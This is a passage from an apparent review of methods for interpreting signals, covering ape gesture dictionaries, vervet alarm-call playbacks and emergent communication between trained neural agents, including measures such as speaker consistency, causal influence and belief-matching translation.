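|---|---|---|
| Big loud scratch | Grooming starts | Responder travels with the sender, an adult |
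| Reach | Responder hands something over | Friendly contact |
| Hand fling (a quick movement of the hand or arm towards the other ape) | Responder moves away | Responder stops what it is doing |
| Directed push | Responder moves into the indicated position | Responder comes closer |
| Grab | Responder stops what it is doing | Responder climbs on the sender |

*Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures* reports that five chimpanzees used the hand fling 39 times. "Move away" accounted for 73 percent of observations and "stop that" for 27 percent.

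The meanings also varied little from one chimpanzee to another. Hobaiter and Byrne could test this for 15 gesture types, using data from 46 individuals. The sender's identity significantly affected the outcomes of only two, and both had the same main outcome across individuals. Someone who has learned what a reach means from one chimpanzee can therefore apply that meaning to the next, without starting over as Blom did for each player.

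### From chimpanzees to bonobos

Graham, Hobaiter and colleagues (2018), in *Bonobo and chimpanzee gestures overlap extensively in meaning*, used the same method on wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They excluded play and analysed more than 2,200 successful gestures of 33 types, finding 14 outcomes. Seventeen of the types had only one outcome.

To compare the two species, they made a table for each, with a row for every gesture and a column for every outcome. A cell contained a 1 if at least two individuals had achieved that outcome with that gesture, and a 0 otherwise. They counted the cells in which the tables agreed, then shuffled the entries at random 10,000 times and counted again after each shuffle. They shuffled in four ways, the strictest of which preserved both the number of outcomes per gesture and the number of gestures per outcome. No shuffled pair of tables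 agreed better than the real pair.

Byrne and colleagues think that apes inherit most of their gestures. Graham and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that two species with similar bodies and surroundings might also learn similar gestures. On either view, knowing what chimpanzee gestures mean helps an interpreter understand bonobos, which it would not do if the gestures were as arbitrary as Suske's cards.

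The comparison depends on how well people can judge whether an ape is satisfied. To check this, Hobaiter coded 100 of the bonobo gestures that Graham had already coded. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.87 for the type of gesture but 0.63 for whether the sender was satisfied, so the judgement specific to this method was the less reliable one. Coders marked 58 percent of the bonobo gestures as successful, compared with 94 percent of the chimpanzee gestures. Bonobos may get what they want less often, or the coders may have applied different standards for success.

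### Can people read the gestures?

Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested whether people who had never worked with primates could understand ape gestures. In an online game, 5,656 people each watched 20 short videos of chimpanzees and bonobos and chose one of four meanings for each gesture. The videos left out what happened before and after the gesture. The correct answer was the outcome that had satisfied the gesturing ape on that occasion.

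Players chose correctly 52 percent of the time from the video alone and 57 percent of the time when they also read a line about the situation, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Since the players never saw the outcomes, their answers give the dictionary some independent support, but this support is limited because the players and the researchers are human and could share the same mistaken ideas about what apes want.

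The four options also helped players a good deal. In *Exploring the Guessing‐Game Experimental Paradigm*, Kuleshova, Ćwiek and colleagues (2026) showed the same videos to 202 people and had them type their own answers. Most answers bore no resemblance to the dictionary's meaning, and the line about the situation did not help. People did best with requests for sex, for food and for another ape to move away, but had only modest success even with these. The options in the original game had told players what kinds of things apes ask for. A field researcher starts with similar knowledge, whereas a stranger with no idea what the sender might want would be more like the people who had to type.

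### What the sender's stopping adds

Suppose again that Wiske has always taken green to mean sun. If Suske sees her pick up the sunglasses and keeps waving the card, the stranger can tell that Wiske has misunderstood, even if he knows nothing about the weather. The method also avoids the problem of responders who copy the signal, because Graham and colleagues recorded replies made by gesture separately and counted an outcome only when the responder did something else.

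Persistence is most informative when an experimenter controls the response. Byrne and colleagues describe a test in which a keeper pretended not to understand an orangutan that was gesturing for food. The orangutan repeated the same gestures at a faster rate when the keeper handed over half of the food it wanted, and switched to different gestures when the keeper handed over a food it didn't want. An observer could therefore tell from its gestures whether a response was partly right or wrong. *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication* (2025) reports that semi-captive elephants similarly kept gesturing when they got only part of what they wanted, and changed their gestures after a failure.

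*The goal of ape pointing* (2018) uses this logic to compare two interpretations of a gesture. An ape points at out-of-reach food for a person who can reach the food but not see it. The ape may want the person to look at the food or to hand it over. If it mainly wants the person to look, it should stop pointing when the person looks at the food and persist when the person looks somewhere else.

However, repeated gesturing is not always a sign of persistence. *Gestural Sequences in Wild Spider Monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)* (2026) cautions that a monkey making several gestures in a row may not be trying to repeat or elaborate a message.

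Stopping is also ambiguous. If a chimpanzee gestures at another, gets hit and stops gesturing, a rule based on stopping alone would translate the gesture as "hit me". Hobaiter and Byrne avoid this by excluding outcomes that the sender could not plausibly have wanted. This is a form of the principle of charity, since the researchers decide in advance what an ape might want. This is reasonable with chimpanzees because, even without understanding any of their gestures, researchers can learn that they like food and grooming and dislike being hit. If the researchers didn't know what a sender might want, they couldn't tell whether it stopped because it was satisfied or because it gave up.

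### Giving up, settling and changing the subject

An ape may also stop because it has given up. Byrne and colleagues accept that this puts some false outcomes in the records, and they rely only on patterns that recur. But false outcomes can recur too. Suppose that an ape that scratches is always asking for grooming, and that 100 attempts turn out as follows.

| Responder's reaction | Sender stops | Sender goes on |
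|---|---|---|
| Grooms the sender | 70 | 0 |
| Walks away | 10 | 20 |

In 80 of the attempts, the sender stops after the other ape reacts. The reaction is grooming in 70 of these (87.5 percent) and walking away in the other ten (12.5 percent). A dictionary might therefore list "move away" as a second meaning, although all ten were refusals. Testing whether a meaning is something apes plausibly want doesn't help, because they often do want others to move away. It would be better to compare how often the sender stops after each reaction. Here it always stops after grooming, but only a third of the time after the other ape walks away.

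Hobaiter and Byrne found that the more often they had seen a gesture, the more outcomes it had, with a correlation of 0.75. They took this as a sign that they had missed some meanings of the rarer gestures. However, mistakes and surrenders also accumulate as observations do, and would produce the same correlation. When Hobaiter and Byrne dropped outcomes with fewer than three cases for a gesture, the average number of outcomes fell from 4.6 to 2.8. (These figures include play.)

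A sender may also settle for something other than what it first wanted. Hobaiter, Graham and Byrne (2022), in *Are ape gestures like words?*, imagine two males of similar rank who each keep gesturing for the other to start grooming. The method assigns one outcome to a whole sequence of gestures, so it can miss bargaining or a change of goal within the sequence.

The method can also miss a longer-term goal. A male chimpanzee who wants to mate with a female may first gesture for her to leave the group with him. He stops gesturing when she follows, but they may not mate until hours or days later. Hobaiter and colleagues point out that he might mean "follow me now", "let's have sex later" or both, but that the method detects only the first.

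The method also cannot detect a gesture that calls for no change in behaviour, such as "keep doing what you're doing" or "this is a good fig tree". The dictionary therefore contains commands but no reports. Apes may communicate only commands, but the method would produce the same dictionary if they also made reports.

Some gestures have several outcomes because their meaning depends on the situation, as it did for the tokens in the banana game. Hobaiter and colleagues report that a big loud scratch means "let's groom" when chimpanzees are grooming and "follow me" when they are travelling. In bonobos, the sender's activity and its age and sex relative to the responder's almost completely distinguish a gesture's meanings. The situation could plausibly explain much of the ambiguity, but apes that are already travelling may well keep travelling whatever gesture they see, so we would also need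 to know how well the situation alone predicts the outcome.

Cartmill (2023), in *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication*, argues that researchers find reliable links between gestures and responses partly because they leave out gestures without such links. Cartmill, who helped to develop the method, cites a study that described 102 gorilla gestures but analysed the functions of only the ten most common. *Elephant gestural communication during agonistic interactions* (2026), which applies the method to elephants in conflict, left out every type of gesture that never led to a satisfactory reaction. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what each gesture achieves, but an opponent has good reason not to comply, so a gesture that every elephant present understood could still be left out.

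### Playing a call with no caller

The satisfactory-outcome method requires a sender that can react to the response. In a *playback experiment*, researchers instead record a call and later broadcast it from a hidden loudspeaker when neither the caller nor whatever prompted the call is there. Cartmill contrasts the two methods, explaining that researchers use the first to look for the sender's goal and the second to test how responders interpret the signal.

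The best-known example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Vervets ran into trees when they heard another vervet's leopard call, but they might have seen the leopard for themselves. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler tested this by playing recorded calls when no predator was around. *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) reports that leopard calls tended to make the monkeys run into trees, eagle calls to make them look up, and snake calls to make them look down. When the monkeys were on the ground, at least one ran into a tree in 8 of 19 trials with leopard calls, compared with 2 of 19 with snake calls.

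The experiment shows that the calls alone can produce different responses, but not what a caller is trying to achieve, if anything, because no caller is present who could stop or keep calling after a response.

A playback may also not show what a call refers to. Cartmill reports that chickens crouch when they hear one alarm call and fly up to a perch when they hear another. Researchers took the first to mean "eagle" and the second to mean "fox". But when they showed chickens a video of a fox overhead, the chickens gave the "eagle" call, and when they showed them an eagle on the ground, the chickens gave the "fox" call. The calls indicate where the attack is coming from. The responses fit both interpretations, so the researchers had to change what the caller saw to find out which was right.

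*Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls* (2023) reports that sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey, answered playbacks with calls of their own in 7 of 100 trials. Each reply belonged to the same category as the call they had just heard, including two replies to another species' leopard alarm. Elija's caregivers similarly answered an unfamiliar sound with the matching sound from their own repertoire. An interpreter could learn from such replies that two calls belong to the same category, but would need other evidence to connect either call with leopards.

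### Sorting calls by computer

Researchers can also classify calls by the situations in which animals make them, without using responses. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) measured the acoustic features of vervet calls and used a statistical method to learn which features distinguish one situation from another. The method assigned 98.7 percent of 235 female alarm calls to the right kind of predator. When they added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4 percent. The calls had looked almost perfectly specific partly because the first analysis included only encounters with predators.

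A classifier of this kind can show that a call carries information about leopards, but not that any monkey uses that information. Cartmill reports that researchers have begun to develop machine-learning and computer-vision tools to avoid human biases in classifying the forms and meanings of gestures. But a tool trained on outcomes that people have coded will learn those people's judgements about when an ape is satisfied. The elephant studies of 2025 and 2026 also rely on human observers to interpret responses.

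Classification and playback work well together. In South Africa, male vervets bark at leopards and also during fights with other groups, and Price and colleagues could barely tell the two kinds of bark apart. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) played each of eight females the same recording of barks twice, once during an encounter between groups and once when no other group was near. During an encounter, the females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and were less vigilant. It made no detectable difference whether the male had barked at a predator or at another group, but with only eight females and one recording of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

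None of the females ran for a tree in either situation. A researcher who waited for that response, based on the 1980 findings, would have concluded that the bark meant nothing to them. Deshpande and colleagues also describe a natural case in which relying on the situation nearly got a monkey caught. During a fight between two groups, several males barked at a jackal that was stalking a monkey away from the front line. The monkeys outside the fight hardly reacted, and the jackal's target saw it only at the last moment and escaped up a tree.

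## Experiments with agents trained to communicate

The vervets' reaction to a bark depended on what else was going on, so the researchers had to wait for a fight between groups to test it. With software agents, researchers can repeat the same situation as often as they like, change only the signal, and measure how likely each reaction is. In *emergent communication* research, the agents start with meaningless symbols and learn to use them because doing so earns reward. Such experiments multiplied after 2016, when researchers began replacing the simpler agents of earlier simulations with neural networks. Most methods for interpreting the resulting codes date from the next few years, and work from 2025 and 2026 builds on them.

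### How a symbol acquires a use

Suppose that Suske and Wiske are neural networks. Suske's network takes in the forecast and gives a probability for each card, and Wiske's takes in the card and gives a probability for each outfit. The networks start with random settings, so the cards have nothing to do with the weather. After each round, a *reinforcement learning* algorithm adjusts both networks to make choices that earned a good reward more likely. A common algorithm called REINFORCE changes a network's settings in the direction

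(*r* − *V*) · ∇ log π(choice | observation).

Here *r* is the reward, *V* is the reward the agent could have expected, and π is the probability that the network gave to the choice it made. The symbol ∇ marks the change in settings that would raise this probability fastest.

One rainy day, Suske happens to show green and Wiske happens to take her raincoat. They earn 1, more than the ½ they could have expected. The algorithm therefore makes green more likely in rain and the raincoat more likely after green, which makes the same success more likely next time. Small accidents early in training determine whether green ends up going with rain or sun.

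Many experiments use a more direct method. If the channel carries numbers that can vary smoothly, the training program can trace a mistake in Wiske's choice back through the message and calculate how Suske should have changed it. Neither method rewards the agents for using a code that people can read.

### Messages that predict an act but change nothing

If agents get more reward once they have a communication channel, they are probably using it. To study how they use it, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished two requirements for communication. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows *positive listening* if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would after an empty message. Almost any pair of agents meets these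 definitions to some degree, so researchers measure how strong each effect is.

One measure of positive signalling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next act *a*:

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) · log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*m*)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of acts and messages. It is zero if the message gives no clue to what the sender will do.

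Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent picks one of two, four or eight actions. Each agent has a table that gives its payoff for every combination of actions, and both agents see both tables. They exchange messages and then act at the same time. Their interests overlap only partly.

The agents did not learn to communicate when the payoffs stayed the same in every round, but when the experimenters drew new payoffs for each round, the agents' messages began to predict their acts. In one pair, an agent clearly announced what it was about to do. Anyone looking at these messages would have thought that the agents were telling each other their plans.

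However, the messages had almost no effect on the other agent. In one test, the experimenters replaced every message throughout training with a random one before the other agent saw it. An agent's messages could then no longer influence the other agent, but speaker consistency was about the same as before.

| Speaker consistency | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
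| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and acts | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows suggest the cause. Each agent normally used the same network layers to choose its act and its message. To choose acts well, those layers had to sort situations by the act that suited them. The message output drew on the same layers, so it reflected this sorting even when its own settings were random. When the two outputs had separate networks, the link almost disappeared.

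The agents could have used this accident, but they had little reason to. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, and these predicted it about as accurately from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message.

An observer who watched only the sender could learn to predict its actions from these messages, much as he might learn that Suske whistles before going out. If he watched the responder, he would correctly conclude that the messages had no effect. On Millikan's view, they also have no content, because no response to them has ever sustained the practice of sending them.

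### Why averages can hide listening

A responder that listens closely can also appear, from the record, to ignore messages. The obvious measure of listening is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's act, which researchers call *instantaneous coordination*. Suppose that two players score by pressing the same button in half of the rounds and different buttons in the other half. Both know which kind of round it is, and the sender always announces its own choice truthfully.

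| | Responder hears "left" | Responder hears "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Same-button round | presses left | presses right |
| Different-button round | presses right | presses left |

The responder relies on the message in every round. But across all rounds, it presses left after half of the "left" messages and half of the "right" ones, so the measure is zero. If we calculate it separately for each kind of round, it is one bit. A single table of tokens and responses fails in the same way for the banana game, where the token's meaning depended on the scene.

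Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the *causal influence of communication*, which they calculate as follows.

1. Set up a round and keep everything else that the responder observes fixed.
2. Give the responder each possible message in turn, and read off how likely it is to choose each act.
3. Weight the messages by how likely the sender was to send them, and calculate the mutual information between message and act within this round.
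4. Repeat this for many rounds and average the results.

This measure gives the responder in the button game its full bit. It also excludes common causes, such as clouds that Wiske has seen for herself. In the trained agents, influence was within 2 percent of the lowest possible score in 89 percent of the games with two acts and 99.9 percent of those with eight. (The scores in the paper have a floor at the logarithm of the number of messages, rather than at zero.)

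Cutting off the channel would be a worse test. Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance might drop even if the messages had never carried any information.

Other trained agents respond to each other's messages. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, gave one agent a fruit and the other a choice of two tools. The agents took turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picked a tool, and both earned a reward if it was the better tool for that fruit. Agents with a memory chose correctly 97 percent of the time when they could communicate and 88.5 percent when they could not. By a measure similar to causal influence, each agent affected the other's behaviour at least once in 78 percent of the games. A classifier trained on the conversations identified the fruit 37 percent of the time, against a baseline of about 6 percent. So training can produce the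 failure that Lowe and colleagues found, but it does not normally do so.

Causal influence does not show what a message means, and a responder that copies would score very high. Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that the measure gives high scores for following orders. A responder that weighs a message against what it already knows and rejects it may act exactly as if it had heard nothing, and so score low. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, suggest a stricter standard that requires the responder's behaviour to differ from what it would do after several other messages. This excludes agents that only notice whether a message has arrived, but it doesn't answer Peters's objection.

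Researchers still use these ideas. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches positive signalling with mutual information and positive listening with the causal effect of messages on actions. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a hunting game where an agent that cannot see turns round as soon as another broadcasts that it has found the prey. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains the sender to have causal influence, and reports that learning suffered in some tasks without this goal. An interpreter should give less weight to high influence in agents trained this way, because they were trained directly to produce it.

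### Translating by belief or by act

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to translate agents' messages into English. The messages were lists of numbers, and the researchers had no bilingual speaker or paired sentences to learn from. They considered two ways to match a message with an English phrase: choosing a phrase that gives a listener the same belief about the sender's situation, or choosing one that leads the listener to do the same thing.

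They show with an example that the two can conflict. Suppose the possible shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon. One language has a name for each shape. The other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The sender sees one of the shapes, and the responder has to pull one of two levers, marked "large" and "small", to match the shape's size.

A translator has to put "hexagon" into the poorer language. "Many" is true, but the responder can't tell from it whether the shape is the hexagon or the octagon, so it may pull the wrong lever. "Few" guarantees that the responder pulls the correct lever, "large", by making it falsely believe that the shape is the triangle.

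This is a serious problem for anyone who learns meanings from responses. A stranger who saw only the lever would conclude that "hexagon" and "few" are synonyms, because they have the same effect on it. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

To do this they need a formula for the belief. Let *x*ₐ be what the sender observes, *x*ᵦ what the responder observes, and *z* the message. If the sender's possible observations are equally likely beforehand, a responder that reasons by Bayes' rule should believe

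β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) = *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*ᵦ) = *p*(*z* | *x*ₐ) · *p*(*x*ᵦ | *x*ₐ) / Σ *p*(*z* | *x*′ₐ) · *p*(*x*ᵦ | *x*′ₐ),

where the sum runs over everything the sender might have observed. Suppose Suske shows green on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of sunny ones, and that Wiske sees dark clouds on three-quarters of mornings before rain and a quarter of mornings before sun. If she sees both a green card and dark clouds, her belief in rain should be 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 92 percent. The card alone would justify 80 percent.

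The quality of a translation from *z* to *z*′ is then the average distance between the beliefs they produce:

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[ *D*(β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*ᵦ)) ].

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The average is over situations in which the messages might occur, and the translator picks the phrase with the lowest *q*. In the example, "hexagon" puts all the probability on the hexagon and "many" puts half of it there, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. "Few" puts none of it there, so the divergence is infinite, and the translator picks "many".

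A translation chosen for its effect on belief might still lead to poor acts, but Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward is lost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the responder always chooses the act with the highest expected reward, and that *q* is at most *D* for every translation used. The pair's average reward through the translator is then at most √(2*D*) lower than it would be with a common language.

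The proof has three steps.

1. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the beliefs produced by the original and the translation differ by at most √(*D*/2) on average. This difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event.
2. Replacing one belief with the other therefore changes the expected reward of any given act by at most √(*D*/2).
3. To compare the act chosen after the translation with the one chosen after the original, one has to make this replacement twice, which gives 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*).

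If *D* is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. But for the hexagon, the bound is √(2 × 0.69), or about 1.18, which is more than the entire reward, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when the two languages already make nearly the same distinctions.

### How well the translations worked

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two reference games, in which a sender has to identify one of two colours or one of two pictures of birds. For most of the scoring, they used a computer model in place of a human listener. The model agreed with people's judgements 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for birds. In both games, matching beliefs worked better than choosing phrases at random or using a *direct* method, which chose the phrase people most often use in the same situations. With colours, the model listener did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than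 with people's descriptions, so the agents seem to have found a more effective way to distinguish colours.

A harder task was a driving game in which two cars had to cross a map without colliding, and neither driver could see the other. The researchers collected English messages from nearly 400 games between people. They then tested whether a listener could tell from a translated message which of two situations the sender had been in.

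| Correct guesses, driving game | Agent's message, model human listens | Person's message, agent listens |
|---|---|---|
| Random translation | 50% | 50% |
| Direct method | 45% | 45% |
| Matching beliefs | 57% | 61% |
| No translation needed (sender of the listener's own kind) | 77% | 85% |

In the driving game, matching beliefs is the only method that beats guessing, and it does so only slightly when translating the agents' messages into English. When an agent drove alongside a replay of a person's game, matching beliefs gave an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the direct method and 1.93 for two agents together. The cars finished in 67 percent of games with either method. The bound on lost reward assumes an ideal listener, but in this game even agents communicating with agents, and people with people, had trouble working out each other's situation.

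Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, needed much less information to translate agents' messages into English. A sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and a receiver had to pick the photograph out of ten. The translation system learned from a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no message paired with a caption. A model trained on English was adapted to the messages, then trained further by translating back and forth between the messages and English.

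The researchers compared the translations with captions people had written for the photographs. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, the translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 depending on the kind of game, while translations of random messages scored 0.07. The translations often named the main object in a photograph but missed the details. The system relies on knowing what the messages are likely to be about. Levy and colleagues used captions for the same set of photographs, but an interpreter who didn't know what the agents were looking at would not have known to choose those captions.

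### An observer that never takes part

In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), Bullard, Meier and colleagues asked whether an outsider could learn a code by watching some senders and then understand senders it had not observed. The senders were simulated robot arms that communicated by moving. Each trained with its own partner to convey up to ten *intents*, such as "yes" or "come here".

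An outsider couldn't work out what arbitrary symbols meant, because each pair might use them differently. Bullard and colleagues therefore made some intents much more common than others and made movement use energy, for every sender. The most efficient code uses the movement that takes the least energy for the most common intent, the next least for the next most common, and so on. Skyrms's game with costly signals offered a similar clue, but here energy use and frequency together can single out one code.

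The researchers trained the observer on one group of senders, telling it their intents, and tested it on another group. The table shows how often it identified the intent correctly when it saw the whole movement and when it received only the amount of energy used. The last column shows how often always guessing the most common intent would have been right.

| Number of intents | Whole movement | Energy only | Always the commonest |
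|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 97% | 67% |
| 5 | 37% | 76% | 44% |
| 10 | 30% | 61% | 34% |

When the observer saw whole movements, it mostly learned habits peculiar to the senders it had watched. It did far better when Bullard and colleagues showed it only the one feature that the senders shared. For ten intents, training the senders to save energy before they learned to communicate raised the score for whole movements to 56 percent. An interpreter with enough evidence may therefore still fail because it doesn't know which part of a signal matters. The researchers knew which part mattered because they had set up the energy penalty themselves.

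### Extracting rules from messages

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents a program that searches for rules linking parts of a message to features of what the sender saw.

1. Group the messages by a known feature of the picture, such as the shape on the left.
2. In each group, find the positions in the message that always contain the same symbol.
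3. Where several positions vary together, treat them as a combination.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in every group, since they distinguish nothing.

In one test, the pictures showed two shapes in various arrangements. One set of senders used ten-symbol messages in which seven symbols never changed. In the other three, the program found a pattern for two filled shapes of different kinds but none for their arrangement. The senders apparently reported that both shapes were filled but not which was which.

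The listeners in this test picked the right picture only 24 to 36 percent of the time, depending on how the agents processed images. On a second set of pictures, cropped from photographs of people, animals and round objects, they were right about 95 percent of the time. But the messages for the second set were harder to break into parts. Similar photographs did not get similar messages, and the program found mainly long combinations that each stood for a single value, such as skateboarding.

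Vanderplaetse and colleagues point out that the program depends on well-structured data. It also looks only for positions that never vary within a group, so it misses a symbol that usually but not always goes with a feature. And it ignores the listener, so it might find a clear rule for a symbol that has no effect on anyone, as in the matrix games.

Other researchers train a classifier to guess the sender's situation from its messages, which allows for looser links between messages and situations. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) reports that such a classifier was right 58 percent of the time for a learned code, compared with 25 percent for guessing and 100 percent for a code designed by people. A low score could mean that the code carries little information or that the classifier can't find it.

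### What each method has to be given

None of these methods recovers meanings from responses alone. The table lists what the interpreter needs in addition to the messages themselves.

| Method | What else the interpreter needs | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | The sender's later acts | Whether messages predict those acts |
| Instantaneous coordination | The responses | Whether messages and responses go together on average |
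| Causal influence | The policies of both agents, and control over the messages | Whether messages change responses |
| Matching beliefs | The sender's policy, the possible states, and records of people playing | The nearest English phrase |
| Unsupervised translation | Captions for the same kind of scene | A rough caption |
| Outside observer | The intents of the senders it learns from | The intents of new senders |
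| ASRD | Labelled pictures | Rules that link symbols to features |

A *policy* here is the full list of probabilities with which an agent chooses its messages or acts. A researcher can get it by running the agent's network in as many situations as necessary, which requires access to the agent but no understanding of its inner workings. Lowe and colleagues looked inside their networks only to explain why the messages predicted acts.

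The two measures of listening use responses but give only a number, and the methods that produce translations or rules do not use responses. Cope and McBurney's decoder infers states from responses, but only when it is given the payoffs. Experimenters in this research usually know the states because they created them, so they have had little reason to try learning what signals mean from responses, as a stranger would have to.

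### Whether success implies a shared code

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether two agents that always succeed use their signals in the same way. They put the agents in separate environments, as a stand-in for agents that perceive the world very differently. In each round, the sender saw a red or a green light and sent a signal, and the receiver then opened or closed a switch. Both learned whether the round had succeeded, but the sender never saw the action, the receiver never saw the light, and neither knew which action was right for which light. The agents took turns in the two roles.

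Kondylidis and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments with two agents each, and the pairs learned to succeed every time. They then checked whether the sender would have responded to its own signal as the receiver did. It nearly always would have in about 40 percent of the runs, and almost never in another 40 percent.

The notation for signalling systems shows why. Each player now has both a code σ for sending and a rule ρ for responding, and β still gives the act that pays in each state. Suske and Wiske succeed in both directions if

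ρ(Wiske)∘σ(Suske) = β and ρ(Suske)∘σ(Wiske) = β.

Neither equation links Suske's code to Wiske's, so he may show green for rain while she shows green for sun on days when she has heard the forecast. Each learns to respond correctly to the other, so the difference causes no errors.

If a third player responds to both Suske and Wiske, that player's one rule for green has to work whoever sent the card, so Suske and Wiske must use the same code. When three agents all played with one another from the start, the sender would have acted as the receiver did in 98 percent of rounds. When two of the three never played together, the figure went back to 50 percent, because no agent then responded to both the remaining agent and one of those two.

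The difference also mattered when the partners changed. After a third agent joined pairs that had trained alone, the average reward settled at 0.80 out of a possible 1. In some pairs the two agents used opposite codes, so the newcomer could not find one signal for rain that both would respond to correctly. Groups of three that had mixed freely returned to 0.99 after a fourth agent joined. The training schedule may explain some of the failure, because the agents stopped trying random choices halfway through the first phase and were slow to change what they had learned.

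"Misunderstanding" seems too strong a word for this. When Wiske answers Suske's green card with a raincoat, she does what the card calls for in his code. They are like two people who speak different dialects but understand each other perfectly. Kondylidis and colleagues have shown that agents can succeed without a shared code, but not that they can succeed when neither agent understands the other's signals.

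The result still matters for an interpreter, because if he learns Suske's code and uses it to read Wiske's cards, he may get every one of them backwards. He may also get the payoffs backwards. For example, if he sees that green means rain when Suske sends it, and that Suske puts on sunglasses when Wiske shows him green, he will conclude that they like to wear sunglasses in the rain, unless he realizes that they may have different codes. He therefore needs to keep a separate record for each sender.

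Bouchacourt and Baroni had already found separate codes in agents that could have shared one. Their agents played both roles in the fruit game, but when an agent played with a copy of itself, its success rate fell from 97 to 67 percent, which is lower than the rate for agents with no communication channel.

Swapping labels may not be enough to translate one pair's code into another's. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) studied agents that succeeded at a steering task 98 percent of the time with their own partners but only 14 percent of the time with partners from other training runs. Optimal codes should differ only by a relabelling within each context, but no relabelling the researchers tried made these codes compatible, so each pair seems to have settled on its own imperfect way of dividing up the task. The messages were both reports and commands, since they carried about as much information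 about where the goal was as about which way to steer.

Cope and Schoots tried to stop agents from settling on a fixed code. They randomly shuffled the symbols in every training episode, so a code from one episode was useless in the next. The agents had to begin each episode by setting up a new code, with one agent sending a symbol for each thing that both could see. Agents trained this way communicated better with partners they had never met. An outsider who could see the same things during that opening stage could learn the code too.

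### Codes that form without feedback

In all of these experiments, the agents learn from feedback on whether a round succeeded. Blythe and Fisch see a paradox in using such feedback to explain where communication comes from. If I can show you that you have understood me, say by pointing at what I meant, I could already communicate it without the new signal. Their 2025 model therefore leaves feedback out.

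In each interaction, some topics are more likely than others. The signaller picks a topic and chooses a signal based on what it remembers others using for that topic. The receiver guesses the topic from the signal and its prior expectations. It then stores the signal under the guessed topic, even if the guess was wrong, and its older memories fade a little.

This does not produce a code in a population of identical agents, but it can when the agents differ. Suppose one agent uses a certain signal for rain 80 percent of the time and another uses it 60 percent of the time. Learning moves both towards their average of 70 percent, but at different speeds. Each agent's speed is proportional to its distance from the average, times its frequency, times one minus its frequency. That product is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.016, for the first agent and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.024, for the second. The second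 agent's frequency therefore rises faster than the first's falls, and the average goes up. A signal that is slightly ahead by chance gets further ahead, but only while the agents differ.

Blythe and Fisch derive a condition for a code to emerge from nothing in a large population:

λα < *C*(1 − *V*) · [*A* − (1 − *V*)/(1 + *V*)].

- λ is the share of old memories lost with each new one, and α is how strongly agents expect any signal to be possible for any topic.
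- *C* measures how much the likely topics vary from one interaction to the next.
- *V* measures how much the agents differ in their use of signals.
- *A* is *alignment*, the degree to which signaller and receiver expect the same topics before any signal.

If the agents are all alike, *V* is 0 and *A* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If *V* is ½, *A* has to be a little over ⅓. The number of topics does not appear in this condition, whereas with feedback a code emerges from nothing only if there are fewer than 1/(λα) topics, because nearly every early attempt fails when there are too many. In simulations with λ at 0.01 and α at 0.05, that limit would be 2,000.

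The receivers in this model only remember, so a stranger would see signals but no responses. He could still learn the code as a new receiver does, by guessing the topic each time, provided he expected roughly the same topics as the agents do.

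## Language-model agents talking to each other and to people

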